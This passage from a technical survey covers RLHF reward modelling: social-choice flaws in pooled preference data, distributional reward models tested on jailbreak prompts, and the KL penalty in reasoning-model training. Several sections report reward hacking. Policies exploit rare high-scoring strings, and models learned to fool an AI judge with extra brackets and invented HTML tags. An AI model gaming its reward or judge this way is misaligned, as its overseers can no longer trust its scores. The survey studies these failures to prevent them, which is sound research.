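Workers judged one part of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, so the data allow a direct test of combining the two goals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. They then gave each model pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

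The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4 per cent of the jailbreak prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7 per cent and the combined model for 25.1 per cent. On ordinary requests, the helpfulness model agreed with labellers about which reply was more helpful 72.6 per cent of the time, the harmlessness model 49.5 per cent and the combined model 68.2 per cent. The combined model was therefore about 4 percentage points worse than the helpfulness model on helpfulness and about 21 points worse than the harmlessness model on jailbreaks.

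The experiment is good evidence that merging helpfulness and harmlessness into a single reward loses information, but it doesn't measure the benefit of keeping them separate. The harmlessness model did no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so a developer with two separate reward models still needs a rule for combining their scores, and the experiment did not test one. It also tested the reward models on fixed pairs of replies and did not test assistants trained on their scores.

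### How pooled comparisons rank answers

Merging people raises a different problem, because the reward model sees only the pooled result of their choices. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z. If the data are plentiful, all pairs are equally common and every answer can have its own score, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when, for each answer y,

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y\succ z)$$

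The right-hand side is the share of comparisons that y wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count always gets the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to Zermelo's work on chess. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF with labellers who disagree.

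The Borda count can differ sharply from average value. Suppose 51 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the other 49 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone always picks the answer they value more, A wins 51 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher Borda count. But A's average value is 0.51, and B's is 0.95.

Inconsistent choices would help here because they carry information about how strongly people feel, as they did for Thurstone. The first group barely prefers A, so its members might sometimes pick B, while the second group almost never picks A. If the first group picked A less than 98 per cent of the time, B would win the pooled vote.

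Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students about university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users then have slightly less to read, but a minority miss information they may need to afford university.

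More data of the same kind can't solve the problem. If 51 per cent of people in the example instead value A at 1 and B at 0, while 49 per cent value A at 0.9 and B at 1, the votes are the same as before, but A now has the higher average value, 0.95 against 0.49. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. They also found that the standard method gets the order right when people's values are scattered around the average in the same way for every answer, independently of their values for the other answers.

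Average value isn't obviously the right goal, though. The Borda count effectively replaces each person's values with ranks, so nobody gains influence by caring more. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging also assumes that a value of 1 means as much for one person as for another, which no preference comparison can establish.

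Even as a voting rule, the Borda count can pass over the majority's first choice and give labellers who understand it a reason to lie. Suppose three labellers rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B 70 per cent and C 20 per cent, so B comes first as the compromise, although a majority prefers A. If the three who prefer A pretend to prefer C to B, B's share falls to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50 per cent, and A comes first.

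Adding paraphrases of an answer can also change which answer ranks first. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time, A beats C 51 per cent and B beats C 90 per cent. B ranks first, winning 65 per cent of its comparisons while A wins 55.5 per cent. If the data also include two rewordings of B that people can't tell from the original, A moves ahead, with 57.8 per cent to B's 57.5. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the data, so that many versions of one answer count roughly as one. To use it, the developer has to define how similar two answers are.

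### When the fitted score reverses a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judged reward learning by two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

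If each answer's score can be set independently, the Bradley–Terry model satisfies the first standard but not the second. In the paraphrase example, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, yet B gets the highest score. In a real reward model, the scores can't be set independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest such case, in which each answer has fixed numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them. They proved that the model can then fail both standards, even if every labeller ranks every answer.

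The proof uses six answers in three close pairs, and the table shows a version with numbers. The features are detail and warmth, measured relative to answer C1. Sixty per cent of people score an answer by its detail plus four times its warmth, while the other 40 per cent simply prefer less detail.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
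| A1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
| A2 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| B2 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| C2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers C2 to C1, but the fitted score puts C1 ahead. One group likes C2 because it is slightly warmer, and the other because it is slightly less detailed. The fit gives detail a weight of about 0.22 and warmth about 0.09, so C2 loses more for its missing detail than it gains for its added warmth. These weights come mostly from the many comparisons between answers that differ a lot. The comparison between C1 and C2 has little influence on them because the two answers are so alike.

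The theorem covers a wide class of convex losses, including the hinge loss, so the result doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that meets both standards. It fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the answer that beats the most others by majority, as long as some choice of weights can produce the ranking and the ranking respects every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm based on similar ideas. On synthetic and real data, the algorithm violated the two standards less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model.

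Micha (2025), one of the researchers behind the theorem, suggested in a one-page summary that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse. The original paper is more cautious, stressing that the results are theoretical and that the aim was not to outperform existing methods. The linear model treats features as fixed, while developers usually train them along with the weights, though Halpern and colleagues cite a later proof that the failure extends to richer models. Complete unanimity is also rare, and the theorem doesn't show how often trained reward models reverse near-unanimous preferences, which has to be measured.

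### How much average benefit pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss. They assumed that each person assigns every answer a value u between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B with probability σ(η(u_A − u_B)), where η measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves.

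If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited data. Nash learning, which trains a model to hold its own against any opponent in pairwise comparisons, achieves exactly this bound. For RLHF without a KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues proved an upper limit equal to the square of the bound. They also proved that its distortion is at least about η when η is large, or twice that of Nash learning.

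| η | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

An example with η = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. A fifth of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but because the logistic curve flattens out, their choices are only four times as far from an even split. The majority is four times as large, so A wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly with one another, so the data provide no reason to choose A, even though its average value is 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08.

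A KL limit can make RLHF far worse. Suppose η = 10 and nearly all the comparisons involve an answer C that the reference model almost never gives, so in practice training can only choose between A and B. Almost everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values only B. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the few people who value it almost always choose it, so B gets the higher score. RLHF then favours B, although A's average value is 500 times as high. Gölz and colleagues proved that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with η and that it also affects DPO, while the original guarantee for Nash learning still holds.

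These figures describe the worst case. The example depends on win rates of about 0.025 and 0.022 per cent, which no ordinary dataset could distinguish. It also requires the comparisons to concentrate on answers that the reference model rarely gives, whereas developers often compare the reference model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF can be when developers do this. In practice, the choice of which answers to compare can still affect whose preferences count, including in Chatbot Arena, where people with very different tasks vote.

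### Finding hidden groups of labellers

A developer has to know that a population is divided before they can serve it better. If everyone's score for A exceeds their score for B by 1, A wins 73 per cent of comparisons. If instead half the people score A higher by 5 and the other half score B higher by 3, the average gap is still 1, but A wins only 52 per cent. A developer who knew how widely the gaps varied could correct for this, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the usual kinds of estimator can't recover that variation from anonymous labels.

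Two labels from the same person are enough to measure it, as in the earlier example of short and long answers. The method trains a model to predict how often one person makes a particular pair of choices. Halpern and colleagues describe related results in which, under additional assumptions, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then pursue goals other than the highest average, such as favouring answers acceptable to everybody.

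Raheja and Pochhi instead state the requirement as rankings of three or more answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes an argument for asking people about three answers at a time. These proposals involve several linked judgments from one person. OpenAI had such data in InstructGPT's rankings but removed the links by splitting the rankings into pairs.

Labellers can also disagree for reasons other than lasting differences between them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a labeller with no preference still has to pick an answer if the form offers no tie. An even split can therefore mean that people hold opposite views or that they have no view.

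### Scoring each answer with a distribution

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, works without knowing who gave each label. The reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the range is a normal curve with mean μ and spread s, and the loss when a labeller prefers A to B is

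$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's law of 1927 with the correlation set to zero and a separate scatter for each answer. A second version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the range can have any shape.

The model can estimate the spread because disagreement moves win rates towards 50 per cent. If answer A's mean is 2 points above answer B's and both spreads are 1, A should win 92 per cent of the time. If A's spread is 3, the figure falls to 74 per cent. The model therefore assigns a large spread to an answer that beats weak answers less often than expected and strong answers more often.

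Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's data without labelling which comparisons concerned helpfulness and which harmlessness. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from disagreement about the same answer. In the version that assumes normally distributed scores, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. The version that uses a categorical distribution gave lower figures but the same pattern. The method thus detected that the combined data mixed two standards.

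They then made the reward more cautious by scoring each answer at the first percentile of its distribution, which for a normal curve is the mean minus 2.33 times the spread. A refusal with mean 1 and spread 0.5 scores −0.2. Harmful but helpful answers had a wider spread, because labellers who judged helpfulness liked them and those who judged harmlessness did not. Such an answer with mean 2 and spread 2 scores −2.7.

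| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious categorical version nearly halved the standard model's failures on jailbreaks but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. The improvement came entirely from caution, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they used the mean. The harmlessness specialist still did much better on jailbreaks, with a failure rate of 3.7 per cent. The method also treats any divisive answer as risky. This helps against jailbreaks, but in the Pell Grant example it would make the chatbot even less likely to mention the grant.

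### Different answers for different groups

An assistant that has information about its users can give different answers to different people. Suppose half the users value only answer A and half value only B. Any policy that treats all users alike gives an average value of 0.5, but a policy that uses each user's group can reach 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one comparison per person and gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The groups can overlap, so the same person can count as both a parent and a coffee expert.

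They tested the new method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they converted into simulated comparisons. For each group, they divided the value of the best fixed policy by the value the group received, and they recorded the highest ratio among six groups, where a higher ratio is worse. This averaged 1.08 for the new method, 1.28 for Nash learning, and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. Nash learning, which learned one policy from everybody, raised the average for the whole population but left the worst-served group worse off than random serving did.

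In a second test, a language model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The new method scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random choice 1.74. Neither test trained a language model, and Brodkey and colleagues picked the groups partly because their preferences differed. The method also requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and a company may not have that information or may not want to use it.

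### Why some single ordering remains

The strongest argument for a single reward is that training one model requires deciding which changes are improvements. If helpfulness and safety have separate scores, a change may raise one and lower the other. The developer then needs a rule for whether to make the change, such as weighting the scores or setting a minimum for one of them.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses such a rule for groups of people. It fits a reward model for each group and trains the language model to maximize the average reward of the group that is doing worst. As *MPO* (2025) explains, this is closely related to an ordinary weighted sum:

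$$\max_\pi\min_k \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]=\max_\pi\min_{\lambda}\sum_k\lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]$$

The weights λ are at least 0 and add up to 1, so for any policy π, the inner minimum puts all the weight on the worst-off group. The method still combines the rewards into one number, and it would give up a large benefit to nine groups for a tiny benefit to a tenth group that is worse off. Scoring answers at the first percentile also yields one number per answer.

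A single reward may also lose little when pooled preferences are nearly consistent. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) studied preferences that a difference between two scores describes almost exactly. They proved that the first step of a natural algorithm for Nash learning gives nearly the same policy as RLHF, and that the remaining correction is small. This supports scalar rewards over methods designed for cyclic preferences. It doesn't address the objection about average benefit, because the example with 51 and 49 per cent has only two answers, so no cycle is possible.

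The argument for a single ordering is sound, but it doesn't determine when to impose the ordering. A developer who keeps separate scores can inspect the weights, change them without new labels, or use different weights for different users. If the developer pools the comparisons first, the weights depend on the mix of data and labellers. Anthropic's public data have the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in separate files, so developers can still score the two goals separately. They can't keep separate scores for each worker's preferences, because the files don't identify the workers.

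## Tests of the KL penalty and its removal from reasoning training, 2024 to 2026

Developers adopted the KL penalty mainly to limit the damage from a faulty reward, although in 2022 Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early. Since 2024, theorists have worked out which faults in the reward it cannot protect against, and many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, mostly for unrelated reasons.

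### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

The penalty depends on how much probabilities change, and a change to a very rare output costs little. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the reference model writes a certain string once in a million answers, the reward model mistakenly scores that string at 1,000,000, and every other answer scores 0. If training raises the string's probability to one in a thousand, the average reward rises from 1 to 1,000. The divergence is only

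$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx 0.006\ \text{nats}$$

At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.0006 points and the gain is 999 points. The other 999 answers in every thousand are the same quality as before, so the reward has risen without the model becoming more useful.

This can happen when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues proved that for such a reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. With a light tail, a small divergence allows only a small gain. For example, if the chance of a reward above x is e^(−x), a one-in-a-million answer scores only about 14, and the same change in probability adds 0.014 to the average.

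Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall instead, so real reward models presumably break one of these conditions. Independence is the most likely one, and Kwa and colleagues accept that it "seems to be violated in practice".

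Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed or light-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, though its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A chatbot that used the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would move 13 nats from its starting point and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points.

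These reward models therefore seem safe from this failure. But their light tails come from the reward rather than the penalty, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF works. A bounded reward, such as the 1 or 0 given by an automatic checker, also prevents the failure because no answer can receive an extremely high score.

### Charging more for large departures

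The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two models' probabilities, where KL divergence averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]-1$$

In the example of the million-point string, the KL divergence is 0.006 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.0.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee from this measure. They assume that the measured reward and the true reward have a correlation of r on the reference model's own behaviour. If Δ is the gain over the reference model and σ is the spread of rewards under the reference model, then

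$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{measured}}}{\sigma_{\text{measured}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

When r is 0.8 and the measured reward has risen by 2 standard deviations, a χ² of 4 means the true reward has risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16, the lower bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the true reward has risen at all. The formula also sets the strength of the penalty, which must be larger when the correlation is weaker. For the million-point string with r = 0.1, the penalty would cancel 994 of the 999 points gained.

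The RLHF experiment used a large reward model's score as the true score and trained against a smaller reward model. The true score was 16.37 before training and 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best coefficient for each penalty, it was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. The KL runs varied by more than this 0.13 difference, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing chi-squared over KL.

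In their other simulations, changing what the penalty measured mattered more. One program set insulin doses and was trained on a reward that put too much weight on saving money. Training with a KL penalty on each dosing decision did not improve on the original program, because small changes to many doses eventually moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in how often each combination of glucose level and dose occurred did much better, and nearly matched training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

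Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line. DPO scores an answer by β log u, where u is the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Their method uses β(u + log u) instead. They kept the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, where DPO's derivation fails. If a very rare answer's reward is 1 point higher than every other answer's and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty makes that answer 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. The best policy under the mixed KL and chi-squared penalty makes it about 9 times as likely.

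One of their examples shows why this helps. Two rare answers are missing from the data, so the reward model extrapolates their scores and rates the worse one higher.

| Answer | Reference model | True reward | Fitted reward | Best policy, KL, β = 0.1 | Best policy, mixed penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 72% |
| Rare and excellent | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.2% |
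| Rare and worthless | 5% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 26% |
| Common and worthless | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2% |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | | | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Raising β to 0.5 brings the KL policy back up to 0.33. But Huang and colleagues proved that in problems of this kind, no β lets DPO match their method as the data grow.

Under Huang and colleagues' general guarantee, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, whereas DPO needs data that cover every policy it might choose. The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which they say is why the number of comparisons also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. They also proved that no method can offer the same guarantee for general preferences, including cyclic ones, so this replacement for the KL penalty depends on keeping the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve.

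"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" tested its chi-squared variant of DPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as judge. With the usual settings, β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the variant won 56.5 per cent of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8 per cent, a difference well within the noise. After four passes, the variant won 48.0 per cent and DPO 38.0. With β at 0.005 and one pass, the variant won 50.6 per cent and DPO 14.7. The chi-squared term mostly helps developers who choose poor settings, so a team whose DPO settings already work has little reason to switch.

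### Dropping the penalty from reasoning models

GRPO, the variant of PPO from *DeepSeekMath*, is the starting point for much of the training of reasoning models. It turns the rewards r₁ to r_G of a group of G answers into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely, within PPO's limit on each update. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

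Earlier RLHF methods subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, calculated for each token. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model at the start of each round of training, so the penalty limited drift within each round but not over the whole run. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) kept the penalty term.

In March 2025 a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong released a system trained without the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) justifies this in a few sentences. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, but a model that learns to reason at length may move very far from its starting point, so the restriction "is not necessary". The system also had no reward model to exploit, because a rule gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

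This is a sensible reason to expect the penalty to hinder training, but the paper doesn't measure whether it did. Its table of results starts with plain GRPO at 30 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and adds five changes in turn to reach 50 per cent, but removing the KL penalty isn't one of them. The system also kept PPO's limit on updates and made 16 updates per batch, so training was still restrained without the penalty.

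*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), from the same month, used ordinary PPO with simple rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Its model started from the same base model as one of DeepSeek's reasoning models and scored higher on three benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps. This shows that reasoning training can work well without the penalty. It doesn't show how much removing the penalty helped, because DeepSeek's training method differed in other ways too.

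*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why a KL penalty might restrict some parts of reasoning more than others. An attempt at a problem may take hundreds of tokens, each of which adds to the penalty, while the paper counts the decision to accept the attempt or try again as a single step. The penalty would therefore mostly limit changes in how a model writes solutions and leave the model fairly free to learn when to check them.

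Training without a reference model can also save a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a reference model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes, most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor. It also has to process every answer written by the model being trained. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the KL penalty "for simplicity and memory saving".

The removal soon spread by copying, as the penalty had. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, lists the removal among several features taken from DAPO. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO's objective for all its reinforcement learning. But some work keeps the penalty, including *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026), which penalizes divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model. Ackermann,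 Noukhovitch and colleagues describe a similar split among large open models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

| Model or method | Year | KL penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 2024 | Kept, with the reference model reset each round | |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 2024 | Kept | |
| *DAPO* | 2025 | Dropped | Reasoning models move far from their starting point |
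| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 2025 | Dropped | Simplicity; results were good without it |
| *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* | 2025 | Dropped | Simplicity and memory |
| *UloRL* | 2025 | Dropped | Follows DAPO |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo, according to Ackermann and colleagues | 2025 | Dropped | Freedom to move away from the base model |
| Kimi, according to Ackermann and colleagues | 2025 | Kept | Stable training |
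| *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* | 2026 | Dropped | Uses DAPO's objective |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* | 2026 | Kept, with a frozen reference model | |

### The gradient of GRPO's penalty

Training code has to use the tokens the model has just written to estimate the divergence, so the term that these developers kept or dropped only approximates the penalty in the formula. The OpenAI researcher John Schulman described the three common estimators, called k1, k2 and k3, in a blog post. GRPO uses k3. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that k3 has the same average as k1, varies less from sample to sample and is never negative.

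A good estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient, and training uses only the gradient. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 50 per cent, and the model in training gives the first 80 per cent. The true divergence is 0.193, and it rises at a rate of 1.39 as the first token's probability increases. A correct penalty should oppose that increase in proportion to the rate. The table shows what each estimator gives, on average, when the code puts it directly in the loss. As before, u is the model's probability for a token divided by the reference model's.

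| Estimator | Formula | Average value (correct: 0.193) | Average gradient (correct: 1.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log u | 0.193 | 0 |
| k2 | ½(log u)² | 0.172 | 1.39 |
| k3 | 1/u − 1 + log u | 0.193 | 1.88 |

The mismatch arises because the model's probabilities affect the divergence in two ways. They appear inside the formula, and they also determine how often each token turns up in the sample. Code that differentiates the estimate on a fixed sample misses the second effect. For k1, what remains averages to zero, so the penalty does nothing except add noise. For k2, the errors happen to cancel and leave the correct gradient, although the estimate itself is biased. For k3, the result is the gradient of the opposite divergence, from the reference model to the trained one:

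$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(1-1/u)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Code that implements DeepSeekMath's formula therefore does not follow the gradient of the paper's stated objective. The older practice of subtracting k1 from the reward avoids the problem, because reinforcement learning accounts for how often each token appears.

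The two divergences are nearly equal for small departures but differ greatly for rare tokens. If training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one half, the ratio u of the new probability to the old is 500,000. The correct gradient opposes that increase with a weight of log u, or 13.1, while k3 gives a weight of 1 − 1/u, which never exceeds 1. With β at 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, the k3 penalty has a weight of at most 0.04, compared with 1.73 for the reward when one answer in four is correct. This may partly explain why developers could remove the term with so little trouble. Comparing GRPO with and without its KL term therefore does not fully test the penalty in the formula.

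### Checkers, judges and reward models

Ackermann and colleagues made the comparison missing from DAPO's table by training small Qwen 2.5 models with and without a KL penalty. They used three sources of reward: a rule that checks answers to school mathematics problems, a language model that judges those answers, and a reward model fitted to preferences. They also tested their own alternative, gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the reward's gradient. This steers training towards models whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly.

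| Source of reward | Model size (billions of parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, accuracy | 0.5 | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, accuracy | 1.5 | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge, accuracy | 0.5 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge, accuracy | 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
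| Reward model, win rate | 0.5 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, win rate | 1.5 | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, win rate | 3 | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

With the rule, the penalty made no difference to the larger model, but the smaller one scored 8 points lower with it than without it. The smaller model started at 3 per cent, so it had to change a great deal. With the AI judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9 per cent without the penalty. The judge was given the correct answers, but models learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. These results support DAPO's choice to remove the penalty when the reward is hard to exploit, but they suggest that removing it may be unsafe when training with a judge or a reward model.

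The reward-model results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 points. One possible explanation is that they made only one update per batch, so PPO's limit had no effect and the penalty mattered more. They also searched for the best penalty strength for each model, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well.

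Gradient regularization had the best result in every row without limiting the distance from the starting model. It lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the more than 7 seconds spent writing the answers. The theory behind it assumes continuous actions, but words are discrete. The largest model in these tests had 3 billion parameters.

Another 2026 method changes the reward to allow for errors in it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the scores for a prompt may be wrong by up to some total amount, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible policy. If three answers score 1, 0.8 and 0 and the total error is at most 1, that policy gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time and the second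 40 per cent. In their experiments, the score from a stronger reward model peaked at 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. They still measured KL divergence, but only to track the model's drift and adjust how much error to allow for.

### Resetting the reference model

Developers can also keep the penalty but replace the reference model with the current model at regular intervals. This limits how far the model can move in each stage while letting it move further over the whole run. Liu and colleagues proposed these reference resets in 2025 to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward late in training.

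Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on Reddit summaries, using a large reward model as both labeller and final judge. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model's summaries won against reference summaries, for two model sizes from each of two families.

| Training method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference model | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
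| GRPO, with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference model | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, with resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

The gains for GRPO are hard to explain by the objective alone. If training reached the best policy at every stage, each stage would multiply the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, and after k stages the result would be

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

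This is exactly the best policy for a fixed reference model and a penalty of β/k, so a weaker penalty should do as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of penalties, and none matched resets. They think resets help because of how they change the course of training. After each reset the gradient first grew and then shrank, and as it shrank the reward model became more accurate on the model's own answers. Two objectives with the same ideal model gave different results, which also counts against Korbak and colleagues' proposal to treat the penalty purely as a description of the ideal final model.

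The advantage was less consistent in the experiments with a reward model and early stopping, where resets scored 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 per cent on the three model sizes, while an ordinary KL penalty scored 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 per cent.

### Forgetting and variety

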